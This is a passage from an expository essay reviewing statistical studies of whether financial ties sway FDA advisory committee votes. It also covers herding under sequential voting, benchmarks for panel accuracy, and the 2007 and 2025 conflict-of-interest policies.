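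The study shows little about the effect of ties to the sponsor, where most people would expect the strongest bias, because only 11 meetings had both a split vote and a voter with such a tie. In those meetings, members with a tie to the company were less likely to vote for its drug, with a relative risk of 0.74. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.39 to 1.39.

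Lurie and colleagues also ran 100,000 simulations in which each member with a tie was as likely to vote yes as the members without ties at the same meeting. They expected about 29.5 yes votes from members with competitor ties, but the actual number was 36, just above the range of 23.5 to 34.5 that chance would normally produce. The number of yes votes from members with sponsor ties was within its expected range.

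It is odd that a tie to a rival company would make someone friendlier to a drug. Lurie and colleagues suggested that their data included too few sponsor ties to detect an effect, or that the FDA's screening had removed more of the serious ones. They also suggested that a tie to any drug company might reflect a generally favorable attitude to the industry. If so, the members with ties would have voted much the same way without the money. Lurie later worked at the FDA and then at CSPI, another consumer group, and still called the relationship "small" in testimony published by CSPI (2024).

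The FDA accepted the calculations but not the interpretation. It argued that someone with a tie to a competitor serves that company by voting against the drug, so these members had voted against their own financial interests. It then paid a contractor, Eastern Research Group, to extend the study. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) added later meetings and committees on biological products and medical devices, for a total of 172 product votes from January 2001 to early 2008. It used the same tests and almost the same definition of a tie, and the FDA supplied details of 131 waivers that were vague in the transcripts.

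With more data, the relative risks moved closer to 1. They were 0.85 for sponsor ties, 1.13 for competitor ties and 1.07 for ties of either kind, and none was statistically significant. In the simulation, members with competitor ties again cast more yes votes than expected, 95 instead of 82.5, a statistically significant difference. Ackerley and colleagues found no evidence that members tended to vote for their own financial interests.

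The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions do. All three relative risks in the later study point in the same direction as in the earlier one, but this is weak confirmation because 74 of the 172 meetings came from the earlier study. The main disagreement is about what a competitor wants, and both sides oversimplified it. A company that sells an established drug would probably like to keep a rival's drug off the market, but a company developing a similar drug might be glad to see the FDA approve the rival's.

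### Conflicts that needed a waiver

Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) covers a longer period, 1997 to 2012, and 5,719 votes at 316 meetings. The institute is part of George Mason University's law school and paid for the study. Its board of overseers, which advises on and reviews its work, included senior lawyers from Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline. The study was about ties of this sort, but they do not make its numbers wrong, and the institute published its methods and results in detail.

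The institute counted a conflict only if the member needed a waiver to take part. It left out smaller reported interests and cases in which a member only appeared to have a conflict. By this measure, members with conflicts cast 663 votes, or about 12% of the total. They voted for approval 64.9% of the time, compared with 62.3% for everyone else.

The researchers then used logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes vote while holding the others constant. Odds are the probability of a yes vote divided by the probability of a no vote, so a 60% chance of a yes vote means odds of 1.5. An odds ratio is one group's odds divided by another's. The odds ratio for members with any waived conflict was 1.12, which would raise a 60% chance of a yes vote to about 63%. It was 1.23 for sponsor ties and 1.09 for competitor ties. None of these results was statistically significant,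 with or without controlling for the drug under review.

A member's role predicted votes better than a waived conflict did. Consumer representatives had 22% lower odds of voting yes than experts, while patient representatives had 34% higher odds. Both groups voted for approval more often when they had a conflict, but patient representatives cast only about 13 votes with a conflict in 16 years, or about 2% of all such votes.

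Permanent members voted for approval at almost the same rate with a conflict (63.3%) as without one (62.7%). Among temporary members, who usually come for a single meeting, the gap was wider (67.4% with a conflict, 61.7% without). The institute suggested that permanent members might care more about the reputations they develop over their four-year terms. If so, frequent turnover could make conflicts more harmful. This hypothesis is worth testing elsewhere, but the evidence for it is weak. The gap among temporary members had a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the researchers looked at several groups, which makes a chance result more likely.

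The voting data are not strong enough to support the institute's conclusion that limiting conflicted experts probably does society more harm than good. A statistically insignificant result can mean that ties have no effect or that the sample was too small to detect one. The estimate for sponsor ties is based on only about 100 votes, and its p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.9 for the odds ratio. At the top of that range, a sponsor tie would raise a 60% chance of a yes vote to 74%.

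### Exclusive ties

The studies discussed so far grouped members whose only tie was to the sponsor with members who worked for the sponsor and several of its rivals. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) separated them. Its sample covered 1,379 members who voted at 379 drug committee meetings from 1997 to 2011. It included 1,168 questions instead of one per meeting, for a total of 15,739 votes. This overstates the sample size, because a member who answers three questions about the same drug has not made three independent judgments. The paper's PubMed entry describes its funding only as support from outside the US government. Pham-Kanter later co-wrote the study of patient and consumer representatives as Genevieve Kanter.

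Members with a financial interest only in the sponsor had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor compared with members without ties, a statistically significant difference. The odds ratio was 1.16 for members with interests in both the sponsor and its competitors, which was not significant, and 4.97 for those who had served on advisory boards only for the sponsor.

If 60% of members without ties vote for the sponsor, their odds of doing so are 1.5. Multiplying by 1.49 gives odds of 2.235 for members with an exclusive tie, which is a probability of about 69% (2.235 / 3.235). The other percentages below come from the same calculation. The ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published p-values.

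| Member's tie | Odds ratio | Chance of voting for the sponsor | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% (assumed) | |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 | 64% | 54% to 72% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% | 61% to 76% |
| Sponsor's advisory board only | 4.97 | 88% | 71% to 96% |

The gap in percentage points depends on how many members without ties favor the drug. If 90% of them did, an odds ratio of 1.49 would put the figure for members with exclusive ties at 93%, only three percentage points higher. Kanter put the overall effect of a sponsor tie at about 10 percentage points in a conference talk reported in AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*. She described a rise from 50% to 85% for members who had served on the sponsor's advisory board or had an ownership stake.

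Exclusive ties could plausibly matter more for several reasons. A member who consults for the sponsor and three of its rivals depends less on any one of them, and a vote that pleases one client may annoy another. Such a member may also simply be a leading researcher whom every company wants to hire. A member who serves on one company's advisory board has a closer relationship with that company, helps it succeed, and may come to identify with its product.

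However, the difference between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be due to chance. One result was significant and the other was not, but their ranges overlap heavily. The evidence of an effect is much stronger for advisory board members, but the estimate is very imprecise. The true odds ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 15, and estimates that stand out from a noisy set tend to be too high. It is reasonable to treat service on the sponsor's board as a warning sign, but not to expect such members to vote for the sponsor 88% of the time.

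### Why the results differ

The definition of a tie can reverse the result. In *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, Cooper and Golec (2019) found a consistent but weak positive relationship between conflicts and votes for approval when they used the FDA's narrow measure of conflicts. With a broader measure, the relationship was negative and statistically significant, so members with ties were less likely to vote for approval. Both authors had worked on the Searle report, and Golec had chaired its task force, so their article is not an independent check on it.

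| Study | Sample | What counted as a tie | Result for members with ties | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues | 76 product votes, 2001–2004 | Conflicts announced at the meeting | Relative risk 0.74 (sponsor), 1.20* (competitor) | Public Citizen |
| Ackerley and colleagues | 172 product votes, 2001–2008 | Almost the same | Relative risk 0.85 (sponsor), 1.13 (competitor) | FDA |
| Searle Civil Justice Institute | 5,719 individual votes, 1997–2012 | Conflicts that needed a waiver | Odds ratio 1.23 (sponsor), 1.09 (competitor) | The institute itself |
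| Pham-Kanter | 15,739 question-votes, 1997–2011 | Reported interests, split by whether they were exclusive | Odds ratio 1.49* (sponsor only), 1.16 (both) | A source outside the US government |
| Cooper and Golec | Votes on drug approval | The FDA's measure, then a broader one | Weakly positive, then negative* | Both authors had worked on the Searle report |

\* Statistically significant.

A narrow definition of conflict puts people with smaller or less direct ties in the comparison group. In the Searle data, a member with a reported interest that needed no waiver counts as having no conflict. A patient representative whose organization depended on the sponsor's donations would usually be counted the same way. Kanter and Mankowitz found this kind of tie at about one meeting in nine. If such ties make people more favorable to the sponsor, they raise the comparison group's approval rate and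 make the measured gap too small.

Most studies also found far more ties to competitors than to sponsors. Ackerley and colleagues recorded 695 competitor ties and 212 sponsor ties. In the Searle data from 2002 on, 89% of conflicts involved a competitor and only about 25% involved the sponsor, with some members having both. An estimate for "any conflict" therefore mainly reflects competitor ties and is of little use for judging whether the sponsor's own consultants favor the sponsor.

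The FDA's screening is harder to allow for. If officials do it well, the members who remain are those whose ties were too weak to affect their votes, and researchers will find no difference between the votes of members with and without ties. That result would not be evidence that the FDA could safely stop screening. The ties that remained were often modest. In the Searle data, the median consulting tie was $5,000 and the median shareholding was $15,000, based on the midpoints of the ranges that members reported. Golec and Vernon (2009), in *What's the "Interest" in FDA Drug Advisory Committee Conflicts of Interest?*, found that committee meetings had weak or statistically insignificant effects on the share prices of affected companies, so a member with $15,000 of shares might gain very little from a favorable vote. A consultant, however, could lose all future work from an annoyed client even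 if the share price did not move.

Experts may also have ties because they already favor the treatment, since a drug's maker is more likely to seek advice from people who think it promising. This could explain some or all of the advisory board result. Controlling for the drug does not rule this out, because specialists voting on the same drug can disagree about it from the start. Following the same members before and after they acquired a tie would provide better evidence.

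Financial ties may reflect ability as well as opinion, since companies like to hire good scientists. In an earlier version of their article, *Conflicts of Interest on Expert Committees*, Cooper and Golec reported that level of expertise and links to advocacy groups predicted votes better than money did. They also associated a 2007 law restricting waivers with a sharp drop in members' expertise. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference paper on the same committees, proposed a statistical model to estimate each member's skill separately from any bias associated with a tie. Comparing raw approval rates cannot separate the two, because members with ties who vote yes more often may be biased or may be better at recognizing a good drug.

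The studies' estimates conflict less than their conclusions do. The Searle interval for sponsor ties, about 0.8 to 1.9, includes Pham-Kanter's 1.49. The upper end of Ackerley and colleagues' interval for sponsor ties is a relative risk of 1.10, or 66% against a baseline of 60%, which is within Pham-Kanter's range for exclusive ties. The record is consistent with a small average bias among the people the FDA allowed to vote and a larger one among those closest to the sponsor. It gives little support to the idea that any declared tie makes a member likely to vote for the company.

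### How often conflicted votes changed the outcome

Three of the studies recounted the votes without the members who had conflicts. Lurie and colleagues found that excluding those members would not have changed the result at any of the 76 meetings they studied. Ackerley and colleagues found seven changed results in the 139 meetings with at least one conflicted member, or 5%. The Searle Civil Justice Institute found five changed results among 236 drugs and biological products reviewed from 1997 to 2007, or 2%, and none when it removed only members with sponsor ties.

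Of the seven changes that Ackerley and colleagues found, four made the result less favorable to the product and three made it more favorable. Six created or broke a tied vote. The seventh reversed a nine-to-six vote in favor of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, for children aged one to four without a history of wheezing. Excluding members with financial ties to competitors of its maker, MedImmune, turned the result against the vaccine, so at least four of the nine yes votes must have come from those members.

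Lurie and colleagues also looked at the margin of the vote. Removing everyone with a tie made the margin less favorable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favorable at only eight. But if a committee votes unanimously for a drug, removing any member reduces the margin, even if every member is fair. When Ackerley and colleagues left out unanimous votes and removed only members with sponsor ties, the margin became less favorable at 19 meetings and more favorable at 18.

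A real bias could easily produce such results. Committees in the Ackerley sample averaged about 12 members, two or three of whom had a declared tie. If all of those members had ties only to the sponsor, and this raised each one's chance of voting yes from 60% to 69%, the sponsor would gain about a quarter of a vote per meeting. That would change the outcome only when the committee was almost evenly split.

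Recounting the votes also assumes that the other members would have voted the same way if the excluded members had not joined the discussion. A respected specialist with a financial tie may persuade three colleagues before the vote, and their votes still count after the specialist's is removed. The researchers found no significant relationship between the proportion of conflicted members on a committee and how favorable it was to drugs. This is somewhat reassuring, but it is a crude test of persuasion because one influential member can sway more votes than several quiet ones.

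None of these recounts included the best-known counterexample, a 2005 FDA committee meeting on the risks of three painkillers called COX-2 inhibitors. Members who had received consulting fees from one or more of the drugs' makers cast 93% of their votes in favor of the drugs, compared with 56% for members without conflicts. According to Lurie and colleagues, if the conflicted members had been excluded, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

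The FDA classified that meeting as general rather than product-specific. Lurie and colleagues left general meetings out of their voting analysis, as did Ackerley and colleagues, and the Searle researchers used only votes on particular products. Yet Lurie and colleagues found declared ties in 34% of appearances at general meetings and 23% at product meetings. The recounts may therefore have missed some of the meetings where conflicts mattered most. We can't tell from one famous case how often that happened, and people probably remember it because the result was so striking.

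### The 2026 review and the public speakers

*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026) reviewed 18 studies published between 2006 and 2022. It found mixed evidence on whether members' conflicts affected votes, with some studies finding no significant association. Its search covered only peer-reviewed work in medical databases, so it probably missed the Eastern Research Group and Searle reports, the two that raised the least concern about conflicts. Including them would have left the evidence at least as mixed.

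The evidence was much more consistent for public speakers. These are the patients, relatives, doctors and campaigners who address a committee during its open hearing but do not vote. About a quarter of them disclosed a financial conflict, and those who did were more likely to speak in favor of the product, with odds ratios from 3.0 to 6.1. If 60% of speakers without a conflict supported a drug, those ratios would put support among speakers with a conflict at 82% to 90%.

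A more recent study led by Rand suggests a smaller gap. It covered 1,481 testimonies at 161 meetings, according to HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval*. Of the speakers, 82% supported approval and 43% disclosed a conflict. Those who disclosed one were 11% more likely to support the drug. If that figure is a simple ratio of support rates, about 87% of speakers who disclosed a conflict were in favor, compared with 78% of the others, which gives an odds ratio of about 1.8.

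The true gap may be larger, because the FDA encourages speakers to disclose conflicts but does not require it. One of the researchers said in the Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025) that they had probably missed some conflicts, which would mean counting speakers with undisclosed ties as having none. The researchers also did not check how much money was involved when a speaker disclosed that the sponsor funded their organization.

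A stronger association among public speakers than among committee members is unsurprising, because nobody screens speakers for conflicts and their ties are mostly to the company whose product is under review. Lurie and colleagues found that 89% of speakers' conflicts involved the sponsor, compared with 22% of members' conflicts. They also counted 47 cases in which a sponsor had flown a speaker to the meeting.

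A company has good reason to bring in people who already like its drug. Mass General Brigham's *Positive experiences conflicts of interest dominate FDA drug advisory meetings* reports that 99% of patients and relatives with personal experience of the drug supported approval, and that many had gained that experience through clinical trials. Someone who recovered in a company's trial might accept a free trip to the hearing, and would probably have praised the drug without the free trip. But the committee would hear mostly from patients the company chose to fly in, and less from those the drug did not help.

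## How individual votes become a panel's judgment, and how its accuracy is measured

A biased vote does not always produce a wrong recommendation. Suppose eight members of a committee split evenly over a safe and effective drug, and the ninth votes yes because the sponsor pays her consulting fees. Her biased vote leads the committee to the right answer. A committee whose members have no ties to the sponsor can also misread a trial and recommend a harmful drug. Comparing the votes of members with and without ties can reveal bias, but it cannot show whether ties make a panel's advice worse, because that depends on how the votes combine and what the right answer was.

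### The Condorcet jury theorem

The classic argument for asking a panel instead of one expert is a theorem the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that a question has a right answer, that each member has the same chance p of finding it, and that members err independently. If p is above 50%, a majority of the panel is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows. Adding members makes the majority less likely to be right if p is below 50%.

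If three members judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3). The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time. With nine such members, the majority is right 90% of the time. But if each of the nine is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time.

The result depends heavily on members voting independently. If three of the nine members always vote the same way, the panel's accuracy falls from 90% to 82%, even though each member is still right 70% of the time. If five always vote the same way, they decide every question, and the panel is no more accurate than a single member.

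Ties to the same company could create such a bloc, but so could shared training or reliance on the same flawed study. *Similarity of Information and Collective Action* (2024), a theoretical paper that covers committee voting, assumes that members with more similar backgrounds have more similar information. If so, a strict conflict rule could backfire by leaving a panel drawn from a few similar university departments. Each member might be less biased than the person they replaced, but the members would be more likely to make the same mistake.

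The theorem also requires that the question have a right answer. Skowron (2016), in *What Do We Elect Committees For?*, points out that most work in this tradition assumes a committee's decisions are objectively correct or wrong. That assumption fits the question of whether a drug causes liver failure, but whether the drug's benefits justify the risk is partly a question of values, and two well-informed members may answer it differently without either making an error.

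### Voting in turn and voting at once

Until the end of July 2007, members of FDA committees voted aloud, one after another, and usually explained their votes as they gave them. At a 1999 meeting on the painkiller Vioxx, the first member called on said, "I was hoping I wouldn't be the first one for this difficult question." The FDA then switched to simultaneous voting, first by show of hands and later with electronic buttons. Members now explain their votes only after the count.

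*Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) reports that the FDA's stated reason was that early votes might influence later ones. Suppose the first three members vote yes and the fourth leans towards no. The fourth may reasonably conclude that the other three saw something in the data, and vote yes as well. The fifth then hears four yes votes, but the fourth vote carries no information about what that member thought of the drug. Economists call this herding. It makes members' errors correlated, so the panel loses some of the advantage that the jury theorem predicts.

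Newham and Midjord (2019), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the switch to estimate how common herding was. They concluded that about half of the panelists would vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that panelists actually did so in 9% of the votes cast in turn. The second figure is much lower because earlier votes often agree with a panelist's own view or are too evenly split to outweigh it.

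Newham and Midjord's data, described in a 2021 presentation of their study, covered 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Votes were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in turn and 29% when they voted at the same time. That drop alone does not prove herding, because the drugs or the members could have changed too. They therefore built a model with two types of member, one relying only on a private assessment and the other also learning from earlier votes. They used the exact order of the votes cast in turn to estimate how common the second type was, and the simultaneous votes to estimate how much members agree when they cannot hear each other.

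The model put 55% of temporary members in the second type, which is more prone to herding, compared with 38% of regular members. Both estimates are uncertain by six or seven percentage points, but simpler comparisons are consistent with them. When members voted in turn, first-time members were more likely to side with the majority of votes already cast, and regular members were less likely to. Newham and Midjord suggest that frequent attendance makes people harder to influence. Regular members also seemed to have the most accurate private information, so they had less reason to follow others. Either way, a panel with many newcomers would probably gain more from simultaneous voting than a panel with few.

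Members with a conflict waiver were also 16 percentage points more prone to herding, by the model's estimate. This evidence is weaker because the simpler comparison showed no sign that they sided with the majority more often when voting in turn.

Speaking order itself had only a small effect. The seating plan determined the order and was unrelated to members' education or to whether they were regular members. When members voted in turn, each seat further down the line raised the chance of matching the previous vote by about 0.4 percentage points, which was only weakly significant. Seat position had no significant effect on whether a member sided with the majority so far.

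### How the voting rule changed the discussion

Herding may not be the main reason that unanimity fell. Chan and Markou's *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* studied transcripts of 563 FDA meetings on drugs and medical devices from 1999 to 2016. The share of questions with a unanimous vote fell from about 45% to 26% after the switch. Controlling for product type, committee makeup and other factors, the estimated fall was from 44.5% to 32.1%.

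They argue that the voting rule affects the discussion before the vote. Members who expect to hear their colleagues' votes before casting their own can stay quiet and learn from those votes, while members who must all vote at once have to ask questions first. After 2007, the share of questions that members addressed to a colleague by name rose from 8.0% to 9.9%, and speaking time became more equal.

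Chan and Markou also measured how many different matters each meeting covered. They used software that maps words as points, with similar meanings close together, and calculated how widely each meeting's words were spread. The spread increased by about 3% per dimension on average. This broader discussion statistically accounted for just over half of the fall in unanimity, and once they allowed for it, the remaining effect of the voting rule was no longer significant.

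This does not rule out herding, since narrow discussion alone would not explain why votes depended on the order in which members spoke. A third possibility is that the switch from spoken to silent votes itself had an effect. Urfalino and Costa note that members could no longer qualify a yes or no as they gave it. In the published version, *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (2015), they say that people have underestimated the effect of abolishing oral voting.

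Discussion on the drug and device panels was also broader when members came from more professions and when they had attended more meetings together. The link with shared meetings is a point against rapid turnover, because people who have just met may be more reluctant to say something unusual. Discussion was also broader when the total value of members' financial conflicts was higher, which Chan and Markou attribute to the expertise of the members with conflicts. These are correlations, and a wide vocabulary is only a rough sign of a good discussion.

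### False alarms and missed dangers

A panel that judges risk can err by raising a false alarm about something safe or by missing a real danger. For an FDA committee, these errors are rejecting a good drug and recommending a bad one. A conflict of interest that pushes members in one direction makes one error less common and the other more common.

Suppose nine experts judge 1,000 AI models, of which 900 are safe and 100 are dangerous. Each expert is right 70% of the time about both kinds of model, and their errors are independent. If three of them have a tie to the industry that makes them ten percentage points more likely to call any model safe, those three are right 80% of the time about safe models and 60% of the time about dangerous ones. If the three instead have a career stake in AI being dangerous, with an equal effect in the other direction, these percentages are reversed.

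| Panel of nine | False alarms (of 900 safe models) | Missed dangers (of 100 dangerous models) | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ties | 89 | 10 | 99 |
| Three members lean towards "safe" | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Three members lean towards "dangerous" | 129 | 6 | 135 |

The industry ties reduce the panel's total errors, but only because most of the models are safe, so leaning towards "safe" usually moves the panel towards the right answer. The panel also misses almost 50% more dangers than it would without the ties. It avoids about 33 false alarms but misses four or five more dangers, which is a worse result overall if a missed danger is more than about seven times as harmful as a false alarm. For a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, a missed danger might be far more harmful than that.

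A single accuracy figure can therefore make a biased panel look better than an unbiased one. In studies of real panels, nobody can be sure which products were safe, so researchers have also had to find substitutes for the right answer.

### The agency's decision as a benchmark

The Searle Civil Justice Institute's second report on FDA committees, which Golec and Cooper wrote in 2015, used two such substitutes. It used the same votes and waiver-based definition of a conflict as the institute's 2013 report, and a Pfizer lawyer still sat on the institute's board.

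The first benchmark was the FDA's final decision. The institute argued that the agency's staff evaluate hundreds of drugs a year and take no money from drug companies. Committees recommended approval for 69.6% of drugs and the FDA approved 73.2%. They disagreed about 65 drugs. The FDA approved 40 that committees had opposed and rejected 25 that committees had supported.

Members with a conflict voted against the FDA's eventual decision 23.7% of the time, compared with 25.0% for other members, but the difference was not statistically significant. After controlling for other factors, yes votes from members with a conflict had about 40% lower odds of contradicting the FDA than yes votes from other members. If conflicts had led members to support bad drugs, one would expect those odds to be higher. The proportion of conflicted members on a committee had no significant effect on how often its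 recommendation differed from the FDA's decision.

The evidence on sponsor ties is very thin, because members with a tie to the sponsor cast only 87 of these votes. The published percentages imply that about 18 of the 87 concerned drugs that the FDA rejected, and that three of those 18 favored the drug. That 16.7% rate of yes votes looks better than the 27.0% for members without conflicts, but two more yes votes would have erased the difference.

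The main flaw in this benchmark is that the FDA hears the committee's advice before it decides. If a respected specialist with a conflict persuades the agency to approve a bad drug, the specialist's vote counts as correct. The FDA may also be biased. The report acknowledges that an agency under the industry's influence would tend to agree with conflicted members, and that an agency afraid of scandal would reject too many drugs. In the Searle sample, the FDA was usually more lenient than the committee when they disagreed. But RAPS's *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* describes a study of meetings from 2008 to 2015 that found the FDA was stricter in 75% of disagreements.

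### Share prices as a benchmark

The institute also used the stock market as a benchmark. Investment firms hire experts to study drug trials, so the sponsor's share price should reflect an informed guess about each drug. The institute treated a committee's recommendation to approve a drug as a probable mistake if the share price jumped afterward, because the jump meant investors had expected a rejection.

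For each of 322 recommendations, the researchers took the sponsor's return over the five trading days around the vote and subtracted the return expected from general market movements. The difference was statistically significant in only 81 cases, so investors had usually anticipated the recommendation.

| Average unexpected change in share price | Committees with no conflicts | Committees with at least one conflict |
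|---|---|---|
| All recommendations | −2.1% | −0.1% |
| Recommendation to approve | +5.5% | +3.5% |
| Recommendation to reject | −19.5% | −9.5%* |

\* Significantly different from committees with no conflicts.

Committees with at least one conflicted member made 55% of the recommendations but only 42% of the approvals that surprised investors. In the individual votes, conflicted members at first seemed less likely to go against the market's prediction, but this difference disappeared once the researchers added controls. There was again almost no evidence on sponsor ties, because only 11 of the committees had sponsor conflicts without any other kind.

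The institute concluded that conflicts had no measurable effect on accuracy and that excluding conflicted experts could make the FDA's decisions worse. The share prices do not support that conclusion, because they measure how predictable a committee is. If investors know a committee is lenient, its lenient recommendations will not surprise them. The institute replied that about 80% of the conflicts became public only at the start of the meeting, too late for investors to have allowed for them. That answers the concern about particular conflicts, but investors could still have learned from years of earlier meetings which committees tended to recommend approval. A committee that correctly identifies a danger everyone else has missed will also surprise the market.

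### Later safety problems

Conflicts look worse when judged by harm that appears after a drug goes on sale, which is a more direct sign that a committee made a mistake. In a study summarized by the Searle Civil Justice Institute, Susan Moffitt counted safety alerts and boxed warnings, the most serious warnings on a drug's label, for new drugs from 1986 to 2009. Drugs that had gone to a committee were less likely to have such problems later. Among those drugs, however, problems were more likely if the meeting had included members with conflicts. The members' ties may have led to worse advice, or the FDA may have granted more waivers for unusual and risky drugs that few people understood.

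Chan and Markou used a similar measure to test whether simultaneous voting improved recommendations. They looked at drugs that a committee had recommended and the FDA had approved. Of those from before the switch to simultaneous voting, 8.6% later left the market for safety or effectiveness reasons, compared with 3.4% of those from after it. Among drugs that had no boxed warning at approval, the share that later received one fell from 32.6% to 8.8%. Committees recommended a slightly larger share of drugs after the switch, so they had not simply become stricter.

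The withdrawal figures are based on only six drugs out of 70 and five out of 145. Newer drugs had also been on sale for less time, so fewer of their problems had been found. When Chan and Markou allowed for this, only the fall in new boxed warnings was statistically significant.

It is also hard to tell which reform improved safety, because the FDA tightened its rules on waivers at about the same time as it changed the voting. In the Searle data, at least one member had a conflict at 70% to 90% of meetings until 2008, when the figure fell to 29%, and by 2010 it was 3%. Fewer conflicts could explain some of the improvement. Chan and Markou controlled for the value of members' conflicts, but there were so few conflicts after 2008 that statistics can do little to separate the effects of the two reforms.

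This benchmark also misses wrongful rejections. A bad drug that reaches patients may eventually cause visible harm, but if the FDA rejects a good drug, there is no later use to reveal the mistake. A committee that rejected every drug would therefore have a perfect record on this benchmark. Even a boxed warning does not prove that approval was a mistake, because the drug may still do more good than harm.

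### Estimating the chance of a correct recommendation

Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, tried to estimate both errors without observing the right answer. They used transcripts from 361 FDA meetings between 2007 and 2020, covering 803 questions and 15 committees. They first trained software on members' explanations of their votes to learn which words and phrases go with a yes or a no. They then used it to score what the company and FDA staff said at the meetings, rating each passage as favorable or unfavorable to the product.

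Canen and Iaryczower's model treats each product as either good or bad, and assumes that favorable passages tend to be more common when the product is good. Members start with a belief about the product, update it as they listen, and vote yes if their confidence passes a personal threshold. A member who greatly fears approving a bad drug has a high threshold. With estimates of these quantities, Canen and Iaryczower could calculate how often a committee would reach the right answer in a typical case.

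The chance of a correct recommendation was above 80% for seven of the 15 committees and below 50% for four. The weak committees did badly almost entirely because of their members' thresholds rather than poor information. The antimicrobial and endocrinologic committees approved nearly all good drugs but rejected few bad ones, while the cardiovascular committee did the reverse. Medical device panels had one of the highest overall scores, but their most common error was approving products that should have been rejected. Someone worried mainly about missed dangers might prefer the cardiovascular committee, despite its much lower score.

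This method is weak because the model infers whether a drug is good from what people said at the meeting. If a company's presenters make a bad drug sound good, the software will score their words as favorable and the model may classify the drug as good. A committee that believed the presenters and recommended the drug would then be counted as correct. The estimates are therefore better evidence of how cautious each committee is than of how often it is right.

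Canen and Iaryczower also simulated changes to the committees. Removing almost all discussion with the presenters lowered the chance of a correct recommendation by more than ten percentage points in eight committees. Replacing the members with government scientists, or with experts from top-ten research institutions, often raised that chance slightly, although the effect varied between committees. But the model assumes that members have no private information and learn only from what everyone hears. In the model, a specialist who knows from experience that a trial's main measurement is unreliable has no special value, so the simulations could easily underestimate how much accuracy a committee would lose by replacing one.

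## What panels lose when conflicted experts are excluded

Excluding a conflicted expert removes any bias the tie causes, but the panel also loses the expert's knowledge. Drug companies want leading scientists to run their trials and advise them, and the FDA wants the same scientists on its committees. McComas and colleagues (2005), in *Conflicted scientists*, called this the "shared pool dilemma". Many of the FDA advisers they studied seemed more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by those with minor conflicts, although advisers with ties of their own would have a reason to say so.

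The Searle Civil Justice Institute cited a survey in which about 60% of academic medical researchers said that industry involvement had contributed to their most important scientific work. Those with industry relationships also published more top research articles. Companies may pick productive researchers, or their money may help researchers produce more. Either way, a rule against industry ties will tend to exclude some of a field's most productive researchers.

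### The 2007 cap on waivers and its repeal

US law has provided a rough natural experiment. *Process for Recruiting Members and Evaluating Potential Conflicts of Interest* (GAO, 2008) reviewed 83 FDA committee meetings from 2004 and 2006. Of the 1,218 participants, 200 (16%) had official permission to take part despite a conflict or the appearance of one.

Congress tightened the conflict-of-interest rules for FDA advisory committees in the FDA Amendments Act of September 2007, after press reports of conflicts and bias. The law barred members from advising on a matter in which they or their immediate family had a financial interest. Officials could still make an exception by granting a waiver to someone whose expertise was essential, with or without a vote (Williams 2009, *FDA Advisory Committee Conflict of Interest*). But they had to calculate the share of members with exceptions in fiscal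 year 2007 and reduce it by a further 5% in each of the next five years. If each cut was 5% of the 2007 level, the share would be a quarter lower by 2012. The law also told officials to look harder for candidates in universities, medical societies, and patient and consumer groups.

Conflicts fell much faster than that, and by 2010 only 3% of the meetings in the Searle data had a conflicted member. The cap alone cannot explain such a steep fall. The FDA had also limited the size of the interests it would accept, and the Obama administration took further steps from 2009. Comparing committees before and after 2007 therefore tests a near ban on conflicts rather than the much weaker cap that Congress passed.

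The FDA Safety and Innovation Act removed the cap in 2012, but waivers remained rare. GAO reported in 2026 that annual waivers ranged from zero to almost 4% of meeting participants from fiscal year 2015 to 2024. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 16% figure for 2004 and 2006, which also includes permissions for members who only appeared to have a conflict.

It is hard to know how officials weigh expertise against a conflict of interest. The FDA used to publish a ten-step procedure for deciding, but withdrew it in 2019 and had not published a replacement by March 2026. GAO found that the FDA sent 496 meeting invitations to members of the two committees that review opioids between June 2018 and May 2025, which led to 15 recusals and one waiver. These few recusals may understate the expertise lost to exclusion, because the count leaves out experts whom the FDA never appointed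 because of their ties and those who never applied.

The need for waivers also varies by field. From June 2018 to the end of fiscal year 2024, the FDA granted 24 waivers to members of its cancer drug committee and none to members of nine other drug committees. The same limit would therefore be too loose for some committees and too strict for others.

### The 2025 policy on industry employees

In April 2025 the FDA announced it would limit the appointment of employees of the companies it regulates as official committee members, except where required by law. Commissioner Martin Makary said the evaluation of new products should be independent. The policy allows rare exceptions, such as when only an employee of a regulated company has the necessary scientific expertise.

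The policy probably changed little. According to pharmaphorum's *New FDA head says no more pharma on advisory committees*, a 1997 law requires most of the industry members, who already had no vote. BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won't 'Move the Needle Much'* reported that Kanter reads that law more narrowly, as covering only committees that deal with clinical studies or drug approval. On that reading, committees on other matters, such as the safety of products already on sale, could lose their industry members.

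Losing an industry representative is also different from losing a conflicted specialist. The representative is there to speak for companies, whose employees can still attend meetings and present their views. A university cancer researcher with a consulting contract is there to give independent judgment, and the committee may have nobody else who knows the subject as well.

### The fall in expertise after 2007

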